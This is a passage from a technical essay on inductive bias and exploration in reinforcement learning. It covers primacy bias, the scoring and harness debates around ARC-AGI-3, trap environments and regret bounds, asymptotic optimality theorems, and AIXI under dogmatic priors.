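where $I$ measures the error that remains because the features cannot represent the true values. The first term is the cost of learning the weights and the second is the cost of having the wrong features. Take a small model with $d = 25$ and $I = 0.02$, and a large one with $d = 100$ and $I = 0.001$. After 10,000 episodes, the formula gives the small model a regret of $3{,}500H$ and the large one $10{,}100H$. The lines cross at about 700,000 episodes, and after ten million the small model has about 2.6 times as much regret as the large one. The theorem compares each model on its own hardest environments, so it shows that reversals are possible without showing that this is what happens on Atari.

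### Overfitting the first experiences

A network's bias changes as it trains, because what it has already learned affects what it can learn next. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a post from Mila, the Quebec AI institute, describes an experiment in which researchers let an agent collect 100 interactions and then updated its network 100,000 times on those alone. Afterwards the agent could not learn even from abundant new data, but a fresh agent learned from the data the first agent had collected.

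This comes closer to changing the bias while holding the data fixed than the Atari comparisons do. The slot-machine player who gave up on the better machine lacked the data to correct its belief, but this agent had enough data and could no longer use it. The researchers called the tendency to overfit early experience the primacy bias, after the human habit of giving first impressions too much weight.

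Their remedy was to periodically reset the last few layers of the network to random values while keeping the record of everything the agent had experienced. This resets only the learner, not the environment. It substantially improved performance on Atari with 100,000 interactions and on control tasks. It did not help on a task where a simulated cheetah learns to run, in which the primacy bias was not prominent.

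Agents normally receive far fewer than a thousand updates per interaction, so the first experiment tells us more about what can go wrong than about how often it does. The improvements from resetting are better evidence that the problem also occurs in ordinary training. Later agents also used resets. The agent in Schwarzer and colleagues' *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) combined them with a larger network and exceeded human-level performance on the 100,000-interaction Atari benchmark.

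### What people bring to a new game

People start an unfamiliar video game with expectations that an untrained network lacks. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much these expectations help by altering a game's appearance to hide different kinds of familiar visual cues. Some changes increased the time people took to finish from about two minutes to more than twenty. General expectations, such as that distinct objects matter and that things which look alike behave alike, were especially important.

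Altering the pictures didn't make the game's rules harder to learn for someone with no expectations, so most of the difference plausibly comes from people's priors. Some may come from the altered pictures being harder to make out. The experiment doesn't show whether a machine needs the same priors. Hessel and colleagues cite it as evidence that biases help people learn efficiently, but say that how essential those biases are to intelligent behaviour is far from clear.

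### Priors learned from other tasks

Designers can have an agent learn such expectations instead of writing them in by hand. Meta-learning trains the agent on many tasks so that it starts the next one with a prior suited to tasks of that kind, as in the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues.

How well a learned prior works depends on which tasks come next. Suppose the maker of the 20-press combination lock uses only 16 of the trillion possible codes. An agent that has opened enough of these locks knows all 16 codes and can open a new one within 16 attempts. It appears to learn extremely fast, but it loses this advantage on another maker's locks. An agent that has learned to use the display that counts correct presses may need 80 attempts, but it can open any lock with such a display.

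Two winning entries in competitions on the ARC puzzles illustrate the shift from hand-built to learned priors. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, the winner of the first competition in 2020 searched through combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20% of the puzzles. The 2025 winner solved 24% of a harder set with a four-billion-parameter model that was trained on artificial puzzles and then trained further during the test.

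Enough practice of this kind can replace learning during the test. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones, millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence includes a transcript in which Gemini 3 called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. ARC uses those colours, but the prompt gave only numbers and did not mention ARC.

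### How ARC-AGI-3 measures learning

The foundation's third benchmark, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games that have no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells, has a few keys to press or cells to click, and must find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The designers exclude letters, numbers and familiar pictures to avoid rewarding acquired knowledge. The games rely instead on expectations about objects, geometry, simple physics and things that act with a purpose, so people can still use the kind of prior that Dubey and colleagues found most useful.

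The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people took. Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the baseline $h$ is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. An agent that completes the level in $a$ actions scores

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2 ,$$

up to a cap slightly above 1. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline keeps 25% of the credit, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. Official runs stop an agent at five times the human median, where a completed level would be worth 4%. Later levels count for more, and an agent that completes only the first three of five levels can score at most 40% on that game.

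This makes a score of 100% hard to reach even for people. The foundation calls every game solvable by humans because at least two of the ten testers finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

The squared score also does not distinguish slow learning from failure. An agent that completed every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%, and so could an agent that matched the baseline on most levels and failed the rest.

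### The rise in scores during 2026

The best model scored 0.50% at the benchmark's launch in March. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 9 July and 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that passes observations to a model and returns its actions) and 99.9% with another. By late November, the page listed 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2.

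These numbers do not form a single series. The page does not name the harness in each row, and its 99.95% for Astra corresponds to the higher of Astra's two results. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widespread comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6's 7.8% because the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness as GPT-5.6, Astra scores 62.7%, still an eightfold rise in two months.

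A model can do well on the older ARC puzzles and still do poorly on the newer games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% and 81.7% on the first two ARC benchmarks, which use puzzles, but only 2.55% on the third, which uses games.

### What the harness contributes

Astra's two scores differ largely because of memory. In the Standard harness, the model must select what to record in visible notes that it can read on later turns. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results by reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.

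| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Effort matters a great deal in the Standard harness and hardly at all in the adapter. One explanation is that a model that loses its reasoning has to work out the game again every turn. The odd result at low effort also fits this explanation, because with hidden reasoning switched off, Astra may do more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. But preserved reasoning is probably not the whole explanation, because the adapter also raises the score by more than 60 points when there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve.

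OpenAI had found a smaller gap in July. GPT-5.6 scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history. The official harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. That limit fits at most 42 full grids at one character per cell, so the harness could drop the record of early experiments before the model finished the game.

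The harness therefore changed the data available to the model as well as its bias. The adapter contains no hints about the games, so Astra still had to learn their rules. But training also fits a model to an interface. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, and the Standard harness removes reasoning that they have learned to rely on. In response to OpenAI's July result, ARC Prize said that a common setup makes comparisons fair. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether that setup gave OpenAI's models an older interface with fewer features than Claude's. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses.

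Other harnesses do supply a bias about the task. In one early test, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the rest of the public set. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0.0% on another. The foundation concludes that reading the grid as text does not hold models back. A single game is weak evidence for that, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* states in its subtitle that perception governs the scores.

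Telling a language model how to investigate is a more general bias. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model write its guess about a game's rules as a program. The harness checks the program against what has happened so far, and the model revises it and uses it to plan before acting. The language model supplies a prior over possible worlds, and observations from play rule out most of them. The system reached 95.35% on the public games with GPT-5.6 and about 99% with two Claude models, without any change to the models' weights.

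ARC Prize has not verified these scores, which come from games that the system's designers could study. The designers also reran any game that scored below 80, using a second model or a higher effort setting, and kept the better result. Actions in the discarded attempt did not count against the score. *Schema* (2026), a later paper on the system, again uses the 25 public games because ARC Prize does not release the others for general academic use. ARC Prize does not treat public scores as evidence of progress. To show why, it published a program that scores 100% on those games by replaying human moves.

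### Faster learning or earlier practice

A replay program is an extreme case of prior exposure, and no such program could work on the semi-private games that produced Astra's scores, because the foundation deliberately made those games different from the public ones. It also used description length to test for similarity. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

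Astra's action counts suggest that it learns within a game. With the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It kept notes on where objects were, what the controls did and the order of its planned moves. Once a model grasped a game's mechanics, it generally needed about as many actions as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

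These results do not show where Astra's prior came from. A developer could have trained a model on thousands of invented games in the same format, which would let the model start each new game with good guesses about what the keys do and what winning looks like. The description-length test only compares the foundation's own games with each other, so it cannot detect overlap with a developer's private games. A low action count does not identify the source either, because a prior from practice saves actions just as better reasoning does. In April, the foundation argued that reasoning models work well only in domains that their training covers. Either that claim was too strong or the newer models' training covers games like these.

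Better evidence would come from games in which guesses learned from similar games are wrong, for example because the object that looks like the player is an obstacle. Researchers could compare performance on matched games with ordinary and reversed conventions, much as Dubey and colleagues compared familiar and altered pictures. An agent that relied on practice with similar games should slow down sharply when the conventions change, while one that learned quickly from each observation should need only a few more actions. People would probably slow down too, so they would need to be tested on the same games for comparison.

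The efficiency measure also counts only actions, not money. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the human testers received roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. A bad move in these games loses the agent at most some of its score, although the foundation argues that an agent that takes fewer actions meets fewer hazards. Some games also have an undo key, so pressing an unknown button is often the most efficient way to find out what it does.

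## Why traps defeat guarantees that cover every environment

Pressing an unknown button is a good way to learn what it does only if the agent can carry on afterwards. Suppose an agent faces two buttons, L and R. In one world, L leads to a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and R leads to a reward of 0. In the other world, the buttons are swapped. The two worlds look the same to the agent until it presses a button. Plaut and colleagues call this the Heaven or Hell problem.

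Every algorithm presses L first with some probability $p$, which is the same in both worlds because the agent can't yet tell them apart. Over $T$ steps, its expected regret is $(1-p)T$ if L is the good button and $pT$ if R is. These add up to $T$, so the expected regret is at least $T/2$ in at least one of the worlds. An agent that tosses a fair coin has expected regret $T/2$ in both. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the version for deterministic agents, whose regret is 0 in one world and $T$ in the other.

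Every algorithm also fails for a long time on the combination lock without a display, but an agent that keeps trying eventually opens it. With a trap, the agent loses the same share of the reward however long it lives.

Waiting before choosing doesn't help either. Suppose a third button gives a reward of 1/2, reveals nothing and leaves the choice open. An agent that presses it $w$ times and then presses L earns $w/2$ in one world and $w/2 + (T-w)$ in the other. The two rewards still add up to $T$, so the regrets do too, and the regret in at least one world is still $T/2$ or more. More bad buttons raise this minimum. If only one of ten buttons leads to the good outcome and the other nine lead to the bad one, the agent's regret is at least $0.9T$ in some world.

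### Assumptions that remove the problem

To get a useful guarantee, theorists therefore have to rule out at least one of the two worlds, give the agent more information, or count regret differently. Resets make the bad outcome temporary. If the experimenter resets the environment every 20 steps, an agent that tries one button in the first episode knows which world it is in from then on, and its expected regret is 10 however large $T$ is. Plaut and colleagues also describe a smaller body of work that gives the agent prior knowledge. Some theorists assume that the agent knows exactly which actions cause a catastrophe, and others assume that it knows one completely safe policy.

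A more common assumption is that the agent can get from any state to any other. The diameter $D$, which is the average travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect, is then finite. If the agent could leave the bad state in Kosoy's two-state environment in 1,000 steps on average, $D$ would be 1,000 and the environment would satisfy the assumption.

A finite diameter guarantees that an agent can recover from a mistake, but a short-lived agent may not have time to, so a slow recovery is hardly better for it than a trap. With one early mistake, an agent would lose about 0.1% of its reward over a million steps, but about 63% over 1,000 steps. Leike cites a regret bound that grows like $DS\sqrt{KT}$, where $D$ is the diameter, $S$ is the number of states, $K$ is the number of actions and $T$ is the number of steps. With two states, two actions and $D = 1{,}000$, the bound exceeds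 $T$ for the first eight million steps, even without its constants and logarithms.

Leike and colleagues use a looser condition, which also covers environments that the agent cannot fully observe. Let $V^*_t$ be the best discounted reward that any policy can still obtain from step $t$ onwards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An environment is recoverable if

$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[V^*_t] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[V^*_t]\,\right| \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty,$$

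where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and the supremum is over all policies $\pi$. In words, an agent that behaves as badly as possible until step $t$ and perfectly afterwards must end up with almost the same prospects as one that behaved perfectly throughout.

Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discounting. Suppose bad behaviour can leave an agent 100 steps away from any reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent loses 63% of the value of its future whenever this delay happens, so the environment is not recoverable. Leike and colleagues suggest discount weights of $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ instead, which lengthen the agent's horizon over time. The loss from the same delay is then about 39% at step 10,000 and 5% at step 1,000,000, and it approaches zero, so the environment is recoverable.

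Where the condition fails, even an agent that knows its environment perfectly can have regret that grows in proportion to $T$, because it is short-sighted. For example, if one action gives a reward of 1 per step for ten steps and then 0 forever, while another gives 0.5 per step forever, an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ values the first at 0.65 and the second at 0.5. It knowingly chooses the first action, which is a trap, and loses nearly $T/2$ in undiscounted reward.

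### Optimal from wherever it has ended up

The remaining way out is to judge the agent only from its current position. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two guarantees of this kind. Let $h_t$ be what has happened to the agent before step $t$, let $V^\pi(h_t)$ be the discounted reward that its policy will earn from there, and let $V^*(h_t)$ be the most that any policy could earn from there. In its version for environments with randomness, strong asymptotic optimality requires that in every environment in the class,

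$$V^*(h_t) - V^\pi(h_t) \to 0 \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average gap vanish:

$$\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}\left[V^*(h_k) - V^\pi(h_k)\right] \to 0 \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

An example with two slot machines, one that always pays and one that never does, shows the difference between weak and strong optimality. Suppose an agent plays the useless machine at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the other machine the rest of the time. Only 20 of its first million plays are bad, and that fraction keeps shrinking toward zero, so the agent is weakly optimal. It is not strongly optimal, because it never stops making bad plays, and each one reopens the gap between its value and the optimal value.

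An agent stuck in Kosoy's zero-reward state satisfies both definitions, because $V^*$ and $V^\pi$ are both 0 there. In the Heaven or Hell problem, every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal, because nothing the agent does after its first press makes a difference. Lattimore and Hutter note this and regard it as an apparently unavoidable consequence of learning in environments where some states cannot be left.

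Asymptotic optimality is hard to guarantee across a large class of environments, even though an agent can achieve it by ruining itself. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, meaning those that a computer program could simulate. Suppose that "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must at some point stop playing long stretches of "down". But another environment gives exactly the same rewards until the agent completes one such stretch after that point, and from then on "down" gives 1. The agent never discovers this, so its value stays at 1/2 or less when at least 3/4 is available.

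A policy that uses randomness can avoid this. If an agent explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, exploration becomes ever rarer but never stops, because the sum $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$ has no upper limit. Making this work in every computable environment takes more care, since some plans bring reward only after many steps. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) present an agent called Inq that succeeds in all of these environments, provided that its horizon does not grow without limit. For every length $m$, Inq works out which $m$-step plan it expects to learn most from. It then takes the next step of that plan with probability at most a fixed multiple of the expected information. Because there is only a finite amount to learn, Inq explores less and less over time, but it continues as long as anything worth knowing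 remains.

Other agents meet weaker versions of asymptotic optimality. BayesExp, which explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn enough, is weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age. A form of Thompson sampling approaches optimal performance on average over possible histories. Bayes-optimal agents generally meet none of these versions, because they can stop exploring when they expect further exploration to lose more reward than it gains.

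### Why such an agent tries everything

Leike and colleagues had warned that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, in case it contains treasure. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) formalized this warning in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, with a theorem about agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Its one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that the agent's value does not approach 1, the maximum.

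The first half of the proof shows that if a situation keeps recurring and a program can recognise it, the agent must carry out every computable $m$-step plan from that situation infinitely often.

1. Suppose instead that it does so only $n$ times in its whole life.
2. Imagine an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until someone completes the plan for the $(n+1)$th time, and then pays 1 for ever. A program can simulate it, so it belongs to the class.
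3. The agent never completes the plan again, so it sees the same things in both environments and behaves the same way in both.
4. In the imagined environment, whenever the agent is one step short of completing the plan again, a value of 1 is available. The agent passes it up, and by the No Heaven assumption its own value stays some distance below 1.
5. If this keeps happening, the gap never closes in the imagined environment, so the agent was not strongly asymptotically optimal after all.

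The argument is by induction on the length of the plan. If the plan has one step, the agent is one step from finishing it every time the situation recurs. If the plan has $m$ steps, an agent that carries out the first $m-1$ infinitely often is one step from finishing it infinitely often.

An event is accessible infinitely often if a recognisable situation keeps recurring and, each time, following the same computable plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$, for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The agent tries that plan infinitely often. The chance that the event has still not happened after $N$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows. Therefore, with probability 1, every event either happens or stops being accessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or what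 Cohen and colleagues call incapacitated.

Nearly the same theorem holds for weakly optimal agents, except that an event may remain possible in situations whose share of the agent's time shrinks to zero.

One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out for the rest of his life. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to find out whether it could fly.

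This result is stronger than the one from the Heaven or Hell problem. In that problem, the agent fails because the guarantee requires it to do as well as was possible from the beginning. Asymptotic optimality requires only that the agent eventually do as well as it still can, but agents that achieve it seek out the danger.

But the theorem is itself asymptotic, so it doesn't show when the destruction comes. Suppose an agent presses a dangerous button with probability $1/t$ at each step $t$ from the second onwards, which is enough to press it infinitely often. If every press is fatal, the agent has a one in 1,000 chance of surviving 1,000 steps. If each press has only a one in 1,000 chance of being fatal, the agent has a 98.7% chance of surviving a million steps, and that chance doesn't fall to one half until after more than $10^{300}$ steps. Both agents are eventually destroyed with probability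 1, but the danger to the second is negligible in practice. To judge the danger to a real agent, one needs to know how often it explores and how deadly the hazard is.

### What "No Heaven" and "incapacitated" allow

The No Heaven assumption matters in some of the simplest cases. In Kosoy's environment, the agent gets a reward of 1 for as long as it takes action $a$, so its value can be 1 and the assumption fails. The agent can't do better than this, so a strongly optimal agent may never take action $b$. If $a$ gives a reward of 0.9 instead, the assumption holds. A strongly optimal agent must then eventually take $b$, and taking it once loses all future reward.

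For most real tasks, the assumption seems mild. It allows the highest reward to occur infinitely often, such as at every other step, as long as the agent doesn't get nearly the highest reward nearly all the time. Designers could deliberately break it by giving the agent the maximum reward forever and making sure it recognised this. Cohen and colleagues observe that this would basically amount to freezing the agent's policy. They add that the asymptotically optimal agents known so far try everything even where a heaven exists, so the assumption isn't needed for them.

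"Incapacitated" is harder to defend. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world can't lose the ability to destroy itself without losing many other abilities too. Their example is that psychiatric hospitals treat even a pen as something a patient could use for self-harm. They concede that the word makes no sense for a chess program.

The formal condition is also broader than the word suggests in other cases. Somebody can make an event inaccessible without harming the agent, for example by fencing off a cliff or unplugging a faulty machine. An event also counts as inaccessible if its probability keeps shrinking towards zero. Suppose engineers improve the safeguards after every attempt, so that successive attempts carry a 1%, 0.5% and 0.25% chance of destruction and so on. The chance eventually falls below any fixed $\varepsilon$, so destruction counts as inaccessible.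 But the total chance of destruction stays below 2%, so the agent has probably survived with all its abilities. The theorem shows that a dangerous event cannot stay accessible for ever without happening, but not whether the agent or somebody else can remove the danger in time.

Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destruction" undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything. The theorem covers every event that meets its formal conditions, so it holds under either meaning, and it also covers harmless events that meet them.

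### Narrower classes

The proof needs, for every $n$, an environment that turns into paradise after the $(n+1)$th attempt. Few designers would insist that their agent account for such environments. If the agent may assume that each button always gives the same reward, it can learn that reward from one press. If the reward is poor and each press carries a 0.1% risk of destruction, the agent can stop after that press, having run a 0.1% risk instead of facing certain destruction.

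This protects the agent only from dangers it usually survives. If a button is always fatal, a class of two environments is enough to reproduce the theorem's conclusion. Action $a$ gives a reward of 0.9 in both, while $b$ leads to a reward of 1 for ever in the first and 0 for ever in the second. A strongly optimal agent must eventually take $b$ in the first environment, or it would keep missing a tenth of the available reward. The two environments look identical until it takes $b$, so it takes $b$ in the second one too. It can avoid this only if no environment in the class rewards $b$ more than $a$, or if it can tell the two environments apart without taking $b$.

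Cohen and colleagues defend using a broad class of environments because the real world is not a short list of fully visible states. If their theorem held only for such lists, they argue, one might expect the problem to fade as AI improves, as with crashes by self-driving cars. That is a fair reason to doubt guarantees that assume a simple world. But the theorem covers only agents that meet a particular standard in every computable environment, and a designer can drop that standard. An agent that at some point stops exploring may miss some rewards, but the theorem does not apply to it. Cohen and colleagues similarly call for different goals in research on safe exploration, and propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploring to a mentor.

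### Classes with traps that an agent can still learn

Leike calls a class of environments learnable if some algorithm guarantees regret that grows more slowly than $T$ in every environment in the class. The two worlds of the Heaven or Hell problem form a class that is not learnable, but a class can contain traps and still be learnable. In the simplest case, $b$ is fatal in every environment, so an algorithm whose inductive bias rules out $b$ before it receives any data can learn everything else by trial and error.

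Where the trap's location varies, safe observations must reveal it. Let the agent of the Heaven or Hell problem look at a sign before it presses anything. A look costs one step without reward, and the sign points to the good button 60% of the time, independently at each look. After $n$ looks, the agent presses the button that the sign has favoured. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this is the wrong one is at most $e^{-0.02n}$, so the expected regret is at most

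$$n + T e^{-0.02 n}.$$

With $T$ equal to one million, 691 looks reduce this bound to about 692, or 0.07% of the available reward. The number of looks needed grows only with the logarithm of $T$, so the class is learnable. But for a life of 100 steps, the bound never falls below about 85, which is worse than the 50 that a coin toss guarantees.

The agent also has to know whether the sign usually points to the good button or the bad one. Suppose the class also includes two worlds in which the sign points to the bad button 60% of the time. If the sign points to L more often, then either L is good and the sign is usually right, or R is good and the sign is usually wrong. The agent can't tell these two worlds apart, however many times it looks. The original argument therefore applies unchanged, and the agent again loses at least $T/2$ in one of them. The larger class is unlearnable, even though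 the sign carries information in every world.

A class that includes every computable environment includes, for every warning sign of danger, environments where that sign is misleading. To learn about dangers from a safe distance, an agent therefore needs an inductive bias about which observations indicate which dangers. Data from safe places cannot supply all of this bias, because an environment where the warnings mean the opposite would have produced the same data.

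If a countable class of environments is learnable, a Bayes-optimal agent learns it under any prior that gives every environment positive weight. With prior weights $w_i$ and regret $R_i$ in environment $i$, the agent minimises its average regret $\sum_i w_i R_i$. This average is no higher than that of an algorithm that learns the class, so the average divided by $T$ goes to zero. Since no regret is negative, each $R_i$ is at most the average divided by $w_i$, so $R_i/T$ also goes to zero.

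The division by $w_i$ matters when the agent's life is short. With honest signs and a million steps, the average regret is at most 692 whatever the prior. If the prior gives one of the two worlds a weight of 0.001, the limit on the regret in that world is 692,000, or 69% of all the available reward. Over a billion steps, the limit is about 0.1% of the available reward. An agent may therefore get little protection in a dangerous world that its prior treats as improbable, even when the class is learnable and the signs are honest.

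## How the prior decides whether an agent takes a risk

An agent earns 0.6 per step from an option it knows well. It can instead go through a door it has never opened, but then it can't come back. Under the agent's prior, the reward behind the door is 1 per step forever with probability $p$, and 0 otherwise. A Bayes-optimal agent expects $p$ per step from opening the door and 0.6 from staying, so it opens the door only if $p$ is above 0.6.

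The agent is this cautious mostly because it cannot return to the known option after opening the door. If it could return after one bad step, then with a discount factor of 0.99, opening the door would be worth $p + (1-p) \times 0.99 \times 0.6$, which exceeds 0.6 when $p$ is above about 1.5%.

Suppose one agent starts with $p = 0.7$ and another with $p = 0.5$. The agent at 0.7 opens the door. If the door is bad, the agent learns this from its next reward, but it can't go back and keeps losing 0.6 per step. The agent at 0.5 stays with the known option, which pays 0.6 whatever is behind the door, so its $p$ never changes. If the door is good, this agent loses 0.4 per step and never finds out. Both agents can therefore lose reward for ever, although each made the best decision under its own prior.

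Now suppose that 90% of bad doors have a warning sign in front of them, and so do 20% of good doors. If the agent that started at 0.7 sees a sign, Bayes' rule lowers its $p$ to

$$\frac{0.7\times 0.2}{0.7\times 0.2+0.3\times 0.9}\approx 0.34 ,$$

and it stays out. If it sees no sign, $p$ rises to 0.95 and it goes in. The lack of a sign also raises the other agent's $p$ from 0.5 to 0.89, so that agent opens the door too. Looking first is worth a good deal. The agent at 0.7 expects 0.81 per step if it looks before deciding, and with a discount factor of 0.99 it should be willing to go without reward for up to 14 steps to get a look.

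The figures of 90% and 20% are part of the agent's prior. An agent that starts out believing signs are equally common in front of good and bad doors stays at 0.7 after seeing the same sign, so it goes in.

### AIXI

Somebody has to choose all these probabilities, and one proposal is to derive them from a single rule. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a Bayes-optimal agent whose prior covers roughly every environment that a computer program can simulate. It extends Solomonoff's forecaster to a learner that acts. An environment $\nu$ has the prior weight $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of its shortest description. AIXI follows the policy $\pi$ that maximises

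$$\sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu ,$$

where $V^\pi_\nu$ is the expected discounted reward of $\pi$ in $\nu$. Bayes' rule updates the weights after every observation.

AIXI has no separate rule for exploration. It tries something new when the information should bring in more reward than AIXI gives up to get it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, although AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment.

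Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI explores too little to be asymptotically optimal in all these environments, and Cohen and colleagues add that it may stop exploring. They show how this happens using a prior over a much smaller class of environments. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 has two buttons. Button 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Button 1 gives a reward of 0 until some unknown step $i$, and 1 from then on. The agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to button 1 never starting to give rewards, and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to it starting at step $i$.

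At step 0, there is a 1/4 chance that button 1 already pays. Pressing it once, and going back to button 0 if it fails, is worth

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875 ,$$

which is more than the 0.5 from never trying it. So the Bayes-optimal agent has to explore at some point early in its life. But suppose it presses button 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting point up to step 100, and the probability that the button never pays rises to 102/103. Pressing it again at any later step is worth at most

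$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103}\times 1 \approx 0.455 ,$$

so the agent never does. If button 1 starts to pay at step 500, the agent gets half the available reward for the rest of its life.

The same calculation rules out further attempts after a failure at step 9, so this agent makes at most ten failed attempts in total. With a discount factor of 0.999, the calculation rules out further attempts only after a failure later than step 998. A longer horizon can postpone the last attempt, but the agent still stops trying eventually.

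Button 1 is harmless, so this is a learning trap, and the agent would lose very little by pressing the button again. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring in environments with real traps, since agents that never stop exploring end up destroyed or incapacitated.

### The dogmatic prior

The agent with two buttons at least explores at first. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that some priors prevent even this. Let $\pi$ be any policy that a computer can follow, $\xi$ AIXI's usual mixture of environments, and $\varepsilon$ a small positive number. They add an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 for ever. The new mixture is

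$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

Every environment that had a positive weight in $\xi$ still has one in $\xi'$, so the new prior is as universal as the old one. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior. They prove that AIXI with this prior sticks to $\pi$ as long as $\pi$ looks likely to earn more than $\varepsilon$:

1. At the start, the odds of $\nu$ against $\xi$ are 1 to $\varepsilon$.
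2. While the agent follows $\pi$, every observation has the same probability under $\nu$ as under $\xi$. Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same number, so the odds remain 1 to $\varepsilon$ however long the agent lives.
3. If the agent departs from $\pi$, it expects 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$. Averaged with these odds, that is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$.
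4. If it keeps to $\pi$, it expects the same reward under $\nu$ as under $\xi$. As long as this is more than $\varepsilon$, keeping to $\pi$ is the only optimal action.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent assigns the imagined punishment a probability of 99%, and it may depart from $\pi$ only when it expects no more than 1% of the maximum reward from following $\pi$. If $\pi$ always takes the known option, which gives a reward of 0.6, the agent never opens the door. This is true whether or not there is a warning sign, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same signs.

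The agent keeps learning how much its own policy will earn, and its estimate converges to the truth, as it does for AIXI with any universal prior. But its estimate for the actions it avoids never improves.

If AIXI gets a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can keep it following a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. When AIXI chooses among slot machines, such a prior can keep it playing any machine that pays anything at all, even if others pay more.

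Leike and Hutter name two exceptions. The first is an agent that cares only about its next reward. It succeeds at predicting sequences because no threat about the future can deter it. The second is a prior restricted to fully observable environments in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. If the agent's horizon also grows without limit, the Bayes-optimal policy becomes optimal in these environments under any prior with positive weights, because none of them contains a permanent punishment that could be given too much weight.

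The theorem does not contradict the guarantee for Bayes-optimal agents in learnable classes, because the class of all computable environments is not learnable.

### Why changing the machine costs an agent more than a forecaster

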